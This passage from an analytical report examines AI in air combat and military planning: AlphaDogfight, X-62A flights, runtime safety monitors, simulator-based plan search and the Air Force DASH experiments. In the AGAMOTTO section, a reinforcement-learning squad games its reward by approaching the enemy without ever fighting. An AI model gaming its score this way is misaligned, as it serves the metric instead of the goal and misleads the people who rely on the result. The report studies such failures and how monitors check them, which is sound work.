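Nobody repeated the match with one of the program's advantages removed, so we can't say exactly how much each contributed. The match does provide some evidence about each.

Accurate aim clearly mattered. Bell said in Sandboxx News' *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight* that Heron won many of its fights with Lockheed because the other aircraft's nose was off by one degree. At 1,500 feet, one degree is about 26 feet, roughly half the length of an F-16. DeMay and colleagues also attribute Banger's defeat to Heron's accurate shooting. The Georgia Tech Research Institute, which entered one of the other programs, calls the head-on shot difficult and unusual for fighter pilots. A human pilot who copied Heron's tactic without its aim would face the same risk of collision and score fewer hits.

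The program could aim this well partly because it always knew exactly where the opponent was. The simulator supplied the opponent's position, speed, orientation and remaining health without error, while Banger had to look for the other aircraft through a virtual-reality headset. Major Justin Lee, an F-35 instructor, told Sandboxx News that the hardest part of a dogfight is perceiving what the enemy is doing, because small changes in the tilt of his aircraft reveal his next move. DeMay and colleagues call the perfect information unrealistic, and Darcey agreed that it had given the program a great advantage.

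The organisers tried to compensate for this with a display that showed Banger the opponent's distance, altitude and closing speed, and an icon that pointed to the other aircraft when it was out of view. He also didn't feel the force of his turns, which at nine times gravity would have exhausted him in a real jet. Still, the program had only ever flown in simulators, and Banger did not have years of practice fighting in that headset.

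Heron's program took risks that a pilot would refuse. According to Bell, it gave equal weight to damaging the opponent and protecting itself, and would accept a head-on pass with a 51 percent chance of a kill. That makes sense in a tournament, but if the other 49 percent meant death, a pilot who accepted five such passes would have about a 3 percent chance of surviving them all. The program's record against other programs was much better, at 213 kills and 16 losses, but even at that rate it would have slightly less than an even chance of surviving ten fights. An air force might accept those odds for a cheap uncrewed aircraft. Bell said that Heron could make the program more cautious.

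Lockheed's 5–0 win suggests that a program didn't need to take extreme risks to beat a human pilot in this simulator. Its program also attacked from the front, but it was more careful at close range and exploited the pilot's manoeuvring mistakes. Both programs had perfect information and very steady control, so these advantages probably explain more of the human defeats than Heron's willingness to risk a collision.

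Tactics contributed too. Darcey said that when opponents avoided the head-on pass, Heron's program could still get behind them by ordinary manoeuvring. Banger tested this in the fifth fight by turning hard away and diving to 13,000 feet. He had said of the earlier fights, "That initial turn is where I lose a lot of life" (The Next Web, *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight*, 2020). For a while the program could not aim its gun at him, but it then got behind him and won. The program was evidently good at conventional dogfighting, but one fight is too few to show whether it was better at this than Banger.

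### The X-62A

AlphaDogfight was a preliminary to DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which put AI agents (programs that control the plane) into a real aircraft. Even small differences between computers can change how an agent flies. When the Lockheed team moved its program to a different type of graphics chip, the outputs changed by about one part in a million. The program made fifty decisions a second, and the differences added up until some wins became losses. The team solved this by rounding the numbers. A real aircraft also differs from its simulation in many ways that rounding can't fix, a problem engineers call the sim-to-real gap.

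ACE used the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 that the Air Force flies from Edwards Air Force Base in California. AI agents first flew it in December 2022. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) describes several flights against simulated opponents with simulated weapons. In September 2023 the X-62A flew dogfights against a crewed F-16. DARPA announced this the following April and said that the programme had by then made 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. The two aircraft started with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose engagements, in which they came within 2,000 feet of each other. Safety pilots in the X-62A could switch the agent off but, according to DARPA, never had to during the dogfights.

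DARPA did not say who won, so the flights don't show that the agent's tactics were better than a pilot's. They are good evidence that an agent could fly a real fighter near another aircraft without an accident, but they left out some of the hardest parts of air combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A work did not include real-world sensors or uncooperative opponents. The agent still didn't have to find its enemy for itself, and being spared that task had been one of its great advantages over Banger.

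The training rules mattered again once there were people in both aircraft. The US Air Force manual that contains them is written for aircrew and other personnel, so engineers have to turn a rule such as the 500-foot minimum into numbers for a learning program. They can penalise the program during training whenever it breaks the rule, or add a separate system that stops it from breaking the rule in flight.

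Lockheed's experience in the simulator shows why penalties alone are risky. The team penalised its program for flying low, with the penalty starting well above the 1,000-foot floor. It later tested 13 versions in 300 fights each, and 10 of them flew below the floor at least once, the worst seven times. The version Lockheed entered in the final stayed above the floor in all 300 of its test fights, but that does not rule out a crash in a later one.

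### A monitor that can take control

Fighters already carry systems that override their pilots. On an F-16, an automatic ground-collision system monitors the terrain and the flight path, and if it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up. It does this whether the pilot has fainted, become disoriented or decided to fly low, because it uses only the aircraft's movement and the terrain.

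Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, apply this idea to several limits at once. Engineers give their system a model of how the aircraft moves, a limit that it must respect, and a backup manoeuvre that returns it to a safe condition such as level flight. Many times a second, the system then does the following:

1. It predicts the flight path if the backup manoeuvre started now.
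2. It finds the point on that path where the aircraft would come closest to breaking the limit, and checks that the path ends in a condition the aircraft can safely maintain.
3. If there is plenty of room, it passes on the commands of the pilot or AI unchanged. As the room shrinks, it mixes in more and more of the backup manoeuvre. When none is left, the backup manoeuvre alone controls the aircraft.

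The gradual mixing improves on older systems that take over all at once, because it lets the pilot or AI keep flying close to the limit.

The head-on attack makes a good example. Suppose that the limit is 500 feet from any other aircraft and the backup manoeuvre is a turn to one side at six times the force of gravity. The aircraft again approach each other at 1,250 feet per second, and the opponent flies straight on. In t seconds the turn moves the aircraft sideways by about ½ · 193 · t<sup>2</sup> feet, where 193 feet per second squared is six times the acceleration of gravity. Ignoring the time it takes to roll into the turn and any loss of forward speed, the results are roughly as follows:

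| Distance when the turn starts | Closest the aircraft come | Room above the 500-foot limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 feet | 1,340 feet | 840 feet |
| 4,000 feet | 890 feet | 390 feet |
| 3,000 feet | 520 feet | 20 feet |
| 2,000 feet | 240 feet | none |
| 500 feet | 15 feet | none |

To keep the aircraft at least 500 feet apart, a monitor has to take full control when they are just under 3,000 feet apart, where the gun zone in AlphaDogfight began. Heron's program would have had to give up its main attack under that limit, because it could have done almost no damage before turning away. With a limit of 100 feet, it could have kept firing until the aircraft were about 1,300 feet apart and done a little under half the damage of a full pass. Someone has to choose the limit before the flight, and that choice determines which tactics the program can use.

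In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested their system on the X-62A in 14 scenarios over five flights. A human pilot deliberately tried to exceed the limits on g-force and altitude and to leave a permitted area, and the system stopped him every time. The tests did not involve an AI agent or a minimum distance from another aircraft. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) partly fills this gap with a simulation in which a neural network flew a model of the X-62A towards another aircraft and a similar monitor steered it away.

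Such a monitor suits programs whose moves nobody understands, because it does not depend on the reasons for a move. But its guarantee holds only if its predictions are accurate. In the example, if the opponent also turns to the same side just as hard, the sideways gap never opens and the aircraft collide. Engineers can allow for this with a larger margin, which forces the program to turn away even earlier. A faulty sensor that reports the wrong position for the other aircraft causes the same kind of failure.

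The monitor also misses any mistake that doesn't break one of its limits. An agent can stay 500 feet from every aircraft and well above the ground while it chases a decoy, abandons the bomber it should be protecting or attacks a friendly aircraft. Engineers could write limits for some of these mistakes, such as a ban on firing outside a certain area, but they would have to anticipate each one.

### Small drones, the Gripen and longer ranges

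Chinese researchers reported at around the time of the first X-62A flights that an AI had beaten a human pilot in real flight. According to Flying's *AI-Powered Pilot Dominates Human Rival in Aerial Dogfight*, a team from an aerodynamics centre in Sichuan had an AI fly one small uncrewed aircraft while a person on the ground flew another. The human pilot dived, hoping the AI would follow and crash. The AI instead moved to where it could attack when he pulled up, and the fight was over in about 90 seconds. The AI's manoeuvre sounds like good tactics, but the pilot couldn't feel his aircraft move and depended on a remote link, so his defeat is weak evidence of how he would have done in a cockpit.

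Dogfights are also a small part of modern air combat, which mostly takes place beyond visual range with radar and long-range missiles. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* identifies when to use the radar and when to fire as critical decisions. Firing early gives the enemy more time to escape the missile, but waiting may let the enemy fire first. Radar helps a pilot find the enemy but can also reveal the pilot's own position. Because the missile steers itself, aiming the aircraft to within one degree matters much less than it did for Heron. If a program regularly beat good pilots at this range with the same radar information, that would be much better evidence of superior tactics.

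Between 28 May and 3 June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing tested Helsing's AI agent, Centaur, on three flights of a Gripen E fighter in simulated combat beyond visual range. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and signalled when the pilot should fire, and the pilot could take back control. On the third flight, the opponent was a real Gripen D. The tests show that the agent works in a front-line fighter, but three flights are far too few to compare it with human pilots.

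In tests in late 2025, two uncrewed aircraft, Turkey's Kızılelma and Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, each fired a radar-guided missile that hit a target drone. The targets did not fight back, so neither aircraft had to counter an opponent's tactics.

The US Air Force hopes to buy more than a thousand uncrewed jets to fly alongside its crewed fighters. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* argues that testing on the X-62A is too slow and expensive for a fleet of that size. DARPA's follow-on programme, AIR, is meant to study fights that involve several aircraft and incomplete information. Darcey warned that if Heron's program fought alongside a person instead of one-on-one, it might expect its partner to attack head-on too, and respond badly when the partner sensibly refused.

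## Programs that search for battle plans in simulators

Heron's program controlled one aircraft, and each fight was over within minutes. A program that plans a campaign has to decide where hundreds of units go over days or weeks. Nobody can try out thousands of such plans with real forces, so developers let the program try them in a simulator, much as Eurisko tried its fleets. The method is a loop:

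1. The program proposes a course of action, for example that one battalion crosses the river at dawn while another attacks the bridge.
2. A simulator plays this plan against an enemy.
3. The simulator or a separate program turns the result into a score.
4. The program changes the plan, or the way it makes plans, and tries again.

People choose four things before the search starts, and these largely determine what it finds:

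- The allowed actions. A program that cannot order a retreat will never discover that retreating works.
- The enemy model. A plan may win only because the simulated enemy never moves its reserves.
- The simulator. The one in AlphaDogfight had no debris, which made head-on attacks safer than they are.
- The score. If points depend only on enemy losses, the program may destroy a great many trucks and never take the town.

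Older planning aids left the strategy to people. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) describes CADET, a tool that the US Army funded in the 1990s. An officer entered an outline of the plan, and CADET worked out a detailed schedule and played it against an enemy to see whether it was feasible. This could save a staff a lot of work. Newer systems look for the strategy as well. COA-GPT (2024) used a language model to write plans and tested them in a version of StarCraft II, a game that doesn't model fuel use.

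### SCEPTER

DARPA's Strategic Chaos Engine for Planning, Tactics, Experimentation and Resiliency (SCEPTER) is the best-known attempt to find strategies that planners would not think of. On the programme's web page, *SCEPTER*, DARPA promises "novel and surprising" courses of action and strategies that can compete with human ones, as judged in simulators the military already trusts.

The main difficulty is the number of options. In Breaking Defense's *3 ways DARPA aims to tame ‘strategic chaos’ with AI* (2023), the programme's manager, Aaron Kofford, says that a chess player has a short list of legal moves, while a force about to leave its base could do practically anything. DARPA hired three organisations to narrow the options in different ways.

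Charles River Analytics, a research firm, combines rules of thumb that people supply with others that its program learns from data. Parallax, a non-profit, asks military experts to draw flowcharts of possible events and their consequences. A retired Air Force master sergeant drew one with almost a thousand events. The experts mark each situation as good or bad, and the program explores the chart repeatedly to find the best path. It doesn't need to understand the events, so it runs very fast. It can use only the options in the chart, but it might well find a path that surprises the person who drew it.

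The military's existing simulators are too slow to run millions of times, so the defence contractor BAE Systems uses their output to build a simplified copy that runs much faster. BAE's Marco Pravia told Breaking Defense that human experts have to judge which details the copy can leave out.

DARPA reports simulations running at 10,000 to 100,000 times real time, with up to 10,000 agents. A ten-day campaign therefore takes 9 to 86 seconds to simulate. A few of the best plans then go to detailed simulators and human reviewers.

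The detailed check can catch plans that the fast model overrated, but plans that it underrated never reach that check. If the experts leave darkness out of the fast model, for example, a night attack will score no better than the same attack at noon, and the reviewers may never see the plan that would have worked best.

DARPA has published no comparison of SCEPTER's plans with those of human planners. In 2023 Kofford said that the programme was still at the "can this possibly work?" stage, and that military planners would judge whether its output was useful. BAE has since won a $12 million contract for a second phase. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to develop computer-aided battle planning to find opportunities and weaknesses* describes the research as classified. One purpose of the research is to find weaknesses in plans that people have written. This may be the more practical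 use, because an officer can more easily check one enemy move that would ruin her plan than judge an entire campaign she would never have thought of.

In May 2026 DARPA asked for proposals for another tactics engine. Its *DISCORD* (2026) describes a program that would offer commanders a range of very different strategies and keep adapting them as the situation changes. DARPA hopes that choosing among these strategies will make commanders harder to predict. Intelligence Community News' *DARPA releases DISCORD solicitation* lists game theory and simulation with live sensor data among the methods DARPA wants. Proposals were due in July, so it is too early for results.

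### AGAMOTTO's squad

*AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) covers a much smaller problem in much more detail. Corbett, who works at the US Military Academy at West Point, wants to give squad and platoon leaders a planning tool that works in the field. These leaders may have only a few hours, so Corbett limited the tool to six hours on a computer costing $4,000 to $5,000.

In the test, a squad of about ten soldiers had to destroy an enemy squad of similar size. The simulator used a digital copy of Razish, a mock village at an Army training centre in the Californian desert, and ran at 50 times normal speed. The program used reinforcement learning, starting with random movements. Early attempts took more than eight hours. A later version finished in 3.8 hours. Its reward had stopped rising, which usually means that a program has learned all it will, but the squad had never destroyed the enemy.

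Corbett then changed one training setting at a time:

| Version | Average reward | Enemy killed per attempt | Own losses per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.75 | 0 | 0 |
| No bonus for exploring | 8.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Slower learning | 1.77 | 0 | 1 |
| Shorter time horizon | 8.66 | 0 | 0 |
| No points for individual kills and losses | 2.04 | 1 | 0.5 |

The version with the highest reward killed nobody, and the only version that killed anyone had a low reward. Its total is not quite comparable with the others, though, because it could not earn points for individual kills.

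Corbett thinks the program settled too early on a mediocre solution. The scoring may explain why. Destroying the enemy squad earned 5 points, plus 0.45 for each soldier, for a total of about 9.5. Each decision that brought the program's squad closer to the enemy earned 0.002 points. An attempt could last 5,000 steps, so if the program made a decision at every step, it could earn 10 points just by approaching. Fighting risked a loss of 0.5 points per casualty, and victory ended the attempt, so the program could earn no more points for approaching.

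In the version without the exploration bonus, the squad killed nobody and still scored 8.20. The only other way to earn points was to approach the enemy, so the squad must have earned its score that way. Such a plan would serve the wrong goal, and detecting it required checking the number of enemies killed as well as the reward.

A winning plan would also have needed further checks, because the simulated soldiers could not take cover in buildings, send scouts ahead or call for artillery. Corbett concludes that reinforcement learning alone is probably not enough for planning in the field. He proposes giving the program the leader's plan as an example to improve on, but he has not tested this. The example would probably save a lot of time, since the squad would no longer begin by wandering around the desert. But the program might stay close to the leader's plan and find fewer strategies that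 the leader had not considered. AlphaGo's search also started from human-like moves and still found move 37, but it had a value network to estimate when an unusual move was better.

Corbett did not test the program against human experts. A study with tactical leaders is still to come.

### IFPV and the choice of enemy

*IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separates writing a plan from testing it. The system, from Zhengzhou University in China, plans air raids in which bombers with fighter escorts must destroy a command centre behind several layers of air defence. It uses language models, which already contain some knowledge of tactics, so it doesn't have to start from random movements.

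One language model proposes routes, another estimates each route's chance of success, losses and duration, and a third turns the best options into timed orders for every aircraft. Fixed rules then check the orders for problems with resources, timing and logic, and send a faulty plan back with a list of what to repair.

The finished plan is run in a simulator against an enemy that reacts. The attackers have to follow the plan exactly, while a small language model, trained on earlier simulated battles, predicts where the aircraft will go and directs the defences. Huang and colleagues trained this model to give more weight to bombers than to fighters, because the bombers matter most to the outcome. They also trained a version without this emphasis. It did much worse against two of seven plans, and they suspect that decoys misled it.

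Against this enemy, the system's plans succeeded 61 percent of the time, averaged over an easy and a difficult scenario. Plans by Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose language model, succeeded 49 percent of the time, and those by Qwen3-Max-Thinking less than 3 percent. Against a simpler enemy, the full system succeeded in 86 percent of battles, compared with 72 percent when a single language model wrote the plan in one step. (Huang and colleagues call this a 19.4 percent improvement, which is 14 percentage points divided by 72.)

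The choice of enemy made at least as much difference as the choice of planner. These are the success rates of plans by two other language models when the researchers changed only the enemy:

| Plans and scenario | Simple enemy | General-purpose language model (GLM-5) | Trained enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, easy | 59% | 100% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3, difficult | 65% | 100% | 53% |

Gemini's plans for the easy scenario never failed against GLM-5, so testing them only against GLM-5 would have missed their failures against the simple enemy. GLM-5 was probably the weaker opponent, even though it is a far more sophisticated program.

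However, the two perfect scores seem to come from very few battles. Huang and colleagues report 100 repetitions, but the average losses and enemy shots are all multiples of one-twelfth for Gemini's plans and one-sixth for DeepSeek's, which suggests 12 and 6 battles. If GLM-5 were only as good as the simple enemy, Gemini's plans would win 12 out of 12 about once in 600 tries, so that difference is probably real. DeepSeek's would win 6 out of 6 about once in 13 tries, so that result could easily be luck.

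The trained enemy is harder to beat, but it is only one enemy. As with KataGo, someone who studied these plans and trained an opponent to beat them might do much better.

Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026) measure a simple version of this effect in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*. They wrote a benchmark of 50 invented scenarios, ranging from naval operations to evacuations, and kept one side's plan fixed in each. That side won 92 percent of the time when its enemy used a single randomly generated plan, and 82 percent when the enemy generated eight plans and used the best.

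Even this probably understates the danger. The benchmark rates each plan by itself, adding points for effectiveness and subtracting them for cost and risk, and the enemy picks the plan with the highest rating, whatever the other side plans. A real enemy would look for the plan that does best against the one he faces. Vidra and colleagues did not test human planners, and they say the benchmark is not meant for planning real operations.

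IFPV used human experts only as judges. They ranked seven of the system's plans, and Huang and colleagues compared this ranking with those from a language model and the simulator. The experts put five plans in the same places as the simulator and swapped only the top two. The language model matched the simulator on three. It ranked one plan fourth because the plan looked reasonable on paper, but the experts and the simulator both ranked that plan sixth, and it led to severe losses in the simulator.

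Huang and colleagues take the disagreement about first place as evidence that experts cannot replace simulation. The agreement on the other five plans seems more interesting, because it suggests the experts could mostly tell good plans from bad ones beforehand. But seven plans are a small sample, and the comparison assumes the simulator was right. The simulator is a two-dimensional model in which a battle lasts at most 20 seconds. The experts did not write their own plans, so the experiment cannot show whether the system would have beaten them.

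### A winning plan that runs out of fuel

An invented example shows how a search can go wrong even when the scoring is sensible and the simulated enemy fights well. A tank brigade has to capture a port before enemy reinforcements arrive in 16 hours. The staff wants to attack along the direct road, which is 180 kilometres long and runs through a defended pass. The simulator gives this plan a 60 percent chance of success.

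The program proposes a 420-kilometre detour through the desert. At 30 kilometres an hour, the tanks reach the port in 14 hours, two hours before the reinforcements. Few troops defend the port from that side, and the simulator estimates that the plan has an 85 percent chance of success. If the reinforcements arrive first, the chance falls to 25 percent.

But each tank carries fuel for only 300 kilometres, and the simulator does not model fuel. The engineers add it, first without any resupply and then with trucks that meet the brigade on the way and need four hours to refuel it:

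| Simulator | What happens on the detour | Detour succeeds | Direct attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fuel limit | The tanks arrive after 14 hours | 85% | 60% |
| Fuel limit, no resupply | The tanks stop 120 kilometres short | 0% | 60% |
| Fuel limit and resupply | The tanks arrive after 18 hours | 25% | 60% |

The detour could still work if the brigade could refuel in less than two hours, because it would then arrive before the reinforcements. The staff should run the search again with fuel included, since the program may find a smaller force or a shorter detour that works.

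The simulator could have predicted the results of a hundred staff plans correctly without exposing the missing fuel limit. Officers know how far a tank can go, so they rarely propose a plan that exceeds that range, and the missing limit makes no difference to a direct attack of 180 kilometres. A program that searches through thousands of plans will also try the long routes, and the error gives them scores that no ordinary plan can match. The highest-scoring plan is therefore more likely than a plan picked at random to depend on an error in the simulator.

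Engineers can look for such errors by changing a fact that should affect the result and running the plan again. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) describes software that changes facts, such as a missile's maximum range, partway through a series of simulated battles to test how well planning programs handle the change. In the example, the engineers could give the tanks enough fuel for 100 kilometres instead of 300. If the detour still scores exactly 85 percent, the simulator must be ignoring fuel.

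Vidra and colleagues found a fault of this kind in their own benchmark. Changing a setting that was supposed to alter how a scenario was framed made no difference to the results, because the software stored the setting but never used it. The test works only if someone thinks of the right fact to change, and an officer who has run out of fuel on an exercise is more likely than a programmer to think of it.

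### Results against human planners

No public result appears to show a non-intuitive machine plan beating skilled military planners in a realistic simulation. DARPA has published no such comparison for SCEPTER, and none of the research on AGAMOTTO, IFPV or the benchmark by Vidra and colleagues included a contest with human planners.

Secret systems may be better than the published ones. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, write that several countries are developing such software, but that secrecy makes it hard to judge how advanced it is. (Park works at South Korea's defence ministry.) IFPV shows that Chinese university researchers are working on automated planning and testing it against adaptive enemies, and they have published their code. But it does not show what the Chinese armed forces use, or how well their "AI commander"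 would do against experienced officers. The American position is not much clearer, since SCEPTER's second phase is classified.

A convincing test would give the program and a team of experienced planners the same mission, information and time. Other officers would rate all the plans before anyone ran them, to check whether the machine's plan was non-intuitive. Skilled people would then play the enemy repeatedly in a simulator that the program had not trained in, because one victory could be luck. The US Air Force did compare software with human planners in 2025, but it mainly assessed whether the plans could be carried out, which is easier to establish than whether they would win.

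## The US Air Force's planning experiments of 2025

The Air Force made its comparison in a series of experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. It held three in 2025, each about two weeks long. Software companies and a team of military programmers wrote planning tools during the experiments, and battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight, tried them in a simulated war. Nearly all the results come from the Air Force's own press releases and interviews, which give headline figures without the underlying data.

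### DASH-1: what to do about a target

In April 2025, four companies and the military programmers worked with American and Canadian battle managers. When something appeared on the map, the software had to recommend a response, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. The recommendation had to fit the time available and follow the rules of engagement, which set out when forces may use violence.

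Deb Henley, who works in Air Force public affairs, gives the service's account in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025). The battle managers went through a scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. Their average decision time fell to about a seventh of what it had been, and the software produced three times as many valid solutions. Its error rate was about the same as theirs.

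The order of the two phases may have made the software look better, because the battle managers had practised on a similar scenario before using it. If half of them had used the software first, the Air Force could have separated the software's effect from that of practice.

### DASH-2: choosing a weapon

In July six companies and the military programmers worked on software to help battle managers choose the best available weapon to destroy a target. One strike may need weapons on two aircraft, a third aircraft to gather intelligence, and a data link. Captain Steven Mohan, a battle manager, says in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that finding all of these together is very slow. The options also included Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers and satellites, which most of the battle managers knew less well. The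 software gave them a ranked list of options for each target, often with reasons. Developers sat beside the battle managers during 45-minute simulations and used their comments to improve the software.

Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated thirty times more options than human teams. Two companies' programs each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour. Accuracy was "on par with human performance". In one case, a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

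Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that runs DASH, was more cautious. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he says that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that a person will have to check them for the foreseeable future. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gives the example of the program picking a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather. Thick cloud can block the heat that infrared sensors detect, so the weapon may never find its target. To catch the error, a reviewer has to know both the forecast and how that weapon finds its target.

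The War Zone's headline calls such errors hallucinations, a word that usually means invented facts, but Claude's example is a missing fact, like the fuel limit in the hypothetical tank attack. He blamed the two-week schedule, which left too little time to build in checks.

His warning is consistent with the claim that accuracy was on par. People also make mistakes when short of time, and software with the same error rate and thirty times the output produces thirty times as many faulty plans. If 70 percent of 6,000 solutions are valid, 1,800 are faulty, and even at 90 percent, 600 are.

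### Sixteen times faster, or 400?

The Air Force and the press have published very different speed-ups for DASH-2. Claude said that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software ten in roughly eight seconds. From these figures one can calculate two ratios:

| Measure | People | Software | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole set of plans | 16 minutes | 8 seconds | 120 times |
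| Average time per plan | 5 minutes 20 seconds | 0.8 seconds | 400 times |

Breaking Defense calculated the 400 this way. But Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team that runs DASH, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations "sixteen-fold faster", and neither ratio is close to that. His figure may be an average over all seven teams' software, or it may include the time a person took to read the list and choose. The human baseline is also uncertain, since one battle manager recalled about ten minutes instead of 16. The two speed-ups can't be reconciled without the original timings.

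The number of options has the same problem, because ten plans is about three times as many as three, not thirty times. Claude's figure for the software does fit the two most productive programs, since 6,000 solutions an hour is one every 0.6 seconds.

### DASH-3: whole courses of action

In September 2025 six companies and the military programmers worked with American, Canadian and British operators on complete courses of action. For a bomber attack, they had to add the refuelling, reconnaissance and suppression of air defences that the bomber would need on each possible route. Other problems included moving aircraft away from a damaged base, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled Navy ship.

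Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports these results:

| | Software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Time to generate courses of action | Under 1 minute | About 19 minutes |
| Viable and tactically valid | 97% (best system) | 48% |

The 97 percent figure is for one company's program, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* describes the preparation it required. Everyone received about 20 pages of instructions and data, including tables of how likely each missile or jammer was to defeat a given target. The company had adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its program could use. The "under a minute" figure doesn't include this preparation. People had to remember the same material under pressure, and Ohlund said that they often forgot or confused parts of it.

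The organisers had also deliberately made the task hard for the operators by choosing problems outside their normal training, giving them an hour and keeping them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators also had to use unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data. An experienced staff working on a familiar problem would probably score well above 48 percent. A real crisis may be just as rushed and unfamiliar, but it may also leave no time to tidy the spreadsheets for the software.

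Comparing the best program with the people as a group also favors the software. Suppose seven equally good programs each write 30 plans, and every plan has a 90 percent chance of being viable. There is about a 76 percent chance that at least one program will produce at least 29 viable plans, a score of 97 percent or better. Such luck can't explain a gap as large as the one between 97 and 48 percent, but the winning program might well do worse next time.

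The simulation did not fully include weather, and the organisers manually added effects such as closed airfields. DASH-3 may therefore have been a weak test of whether the developers had fixed errors like the one Claude described. Ohlund said that his team saw no hallucinations, but that does not rule out such errors, because a program can fail to account for cloud without inventing anything.

Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, called some of the software's plans "about 80% solutions", meaning a good start that still needed work. According to Ohlund, none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can execute.

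### What the viability score leaves out

A plan is viable if forces could carry it out within limits such as fuel, range and available weapons. War on the Rocks, a website on defence and strategy, describes the DASH-3 score in similar terms. "Tactically valid" presumably means the plan also makes tactical sense, but the Air Force's account doesn't define it. Breaking Defense reports only that the Air Force evaluated the plans. Neither account names the graders, gives their scoring rules or says whether the graders knew which plans came from a machine.

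The score therefore doesn't show whether a plan would defeat an enemy. A plan that gives a bomber enough fuel, the right weapon and a tanker in the right place is viable, but it could still fail if the enemy moves a missile battery under the bomber's route.

The software's higher score is some evidence that its plans were better, at least under the conditions of the experiment. The people's plans could still have been better overall, but only if their viable plans would defeat the enemy more than twice as often as the software's. For example, if 85 percent of the people's viable plans would defeat the enemy and 40 percent of the software's would, the people would succeed 41 percent of the time overall and the software 39 percent.

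A sound plan that looked strange to the graders could also have lost marks. For example, a program might send bombers without an escort because it has calculated that the enemy's fighters will be on the ground refuelling. A grader who expects bombers to have an escort might call this plan invalid, just as Fan Hui first thought move 37 was bad. No direct evidence shows that this happened in DASH-3, but a score of 97 percent suggests that the best program proposed few plans that its graders found unreasonable. If the Air Force bought software based on this score, companies would have good reason to make their programs' plans look conventional.

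The clearest example of an unfamiliar idea comes from DASH-2. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he would automatically send an RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft to investigate something, but that a satellite might do the job without endangering the aircraft. He had not been trained to use satellites, but a Space Force officer would probably have thought of one. This kind of suggestion is useful, and staff can easily check it by asking that officer. Experts in general would not have rejected it.

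### How long it takes to check 6,000 plans

A reviewer who spent one minute on each plan would need 100 hours, or two and a half 40-hour weeks, to check the 6,000 plans that one program produced in an hour. Keeping up with the program would take 100 reviewers. One reviewer would need five hours to check the roughly 300 plans for a single problem.

Checking also removes most of the speed advantage when the list is short. By Claude's figures, the software needs eight seconds to produce ten plans, and a reviewer then needs ten minutes to check them, at one minute each. People needed 16 minutes to produce three. Checking therefore reduces the software's speed advantage from 120 times to about 1.6 times, although the staff gets more plans to choose from, and someone should check the human plans too. One minute is probably too little time to catch an error like the infrared weapon. War on the Rocks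 points out that judging a polished plan is a different task from building it, because the person who built it knows what it assumes.

Nobody would read all 6,000 plans. Many are probably small variations on one another, and a battle manager could read only the three that the software ranks highest. But if the software ignores cloud, it may always rank plans that use infrared weapons highest. All three plans would then have the same fault, and a good plan might be ranked fortieth.

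Software can do some of the checking. One rule against using infrared weapons through cloud would remove every plan with that fault, and the single fix in DASH-2 would have eliminated more than two-thirds of one program's invalid recommendations. Such rules catch only the errors someone has anticipated. A reviewer has to find the rest, and automation bias may lead her to stop looking after a long run of good plans.

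### Trials in 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three tasks in a two-week experiment called MASH. One company's program recommended what to do about a target, a second company's chose the weapons, and a third company's built the full course of action. Errors can accumulate in such a chain. If each program is right 97 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, all three will be right 91 percent of the time. At 90 percent each, the figure falls to 73 percent. A later program might correct an earlier mistake, but it might also build a convincing plan on it.

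*Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes Captain Adam Sochia, whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task the week before. With the software, the team completed five or six tasks in that time. This is one officer's estimate, and his team had an extra week of practice, but the estimate includes the work people still had to do. Five or six times faster is probably a better guide to the practical gain than 400 times faster.

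The operators at MASH were also the evaluators, and the developers sat directly behind them. The Air Force reports the plans improved in the second week. The software may have improved, or the developers may have learned what these evaluators liked. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund says the analysis was still under way.

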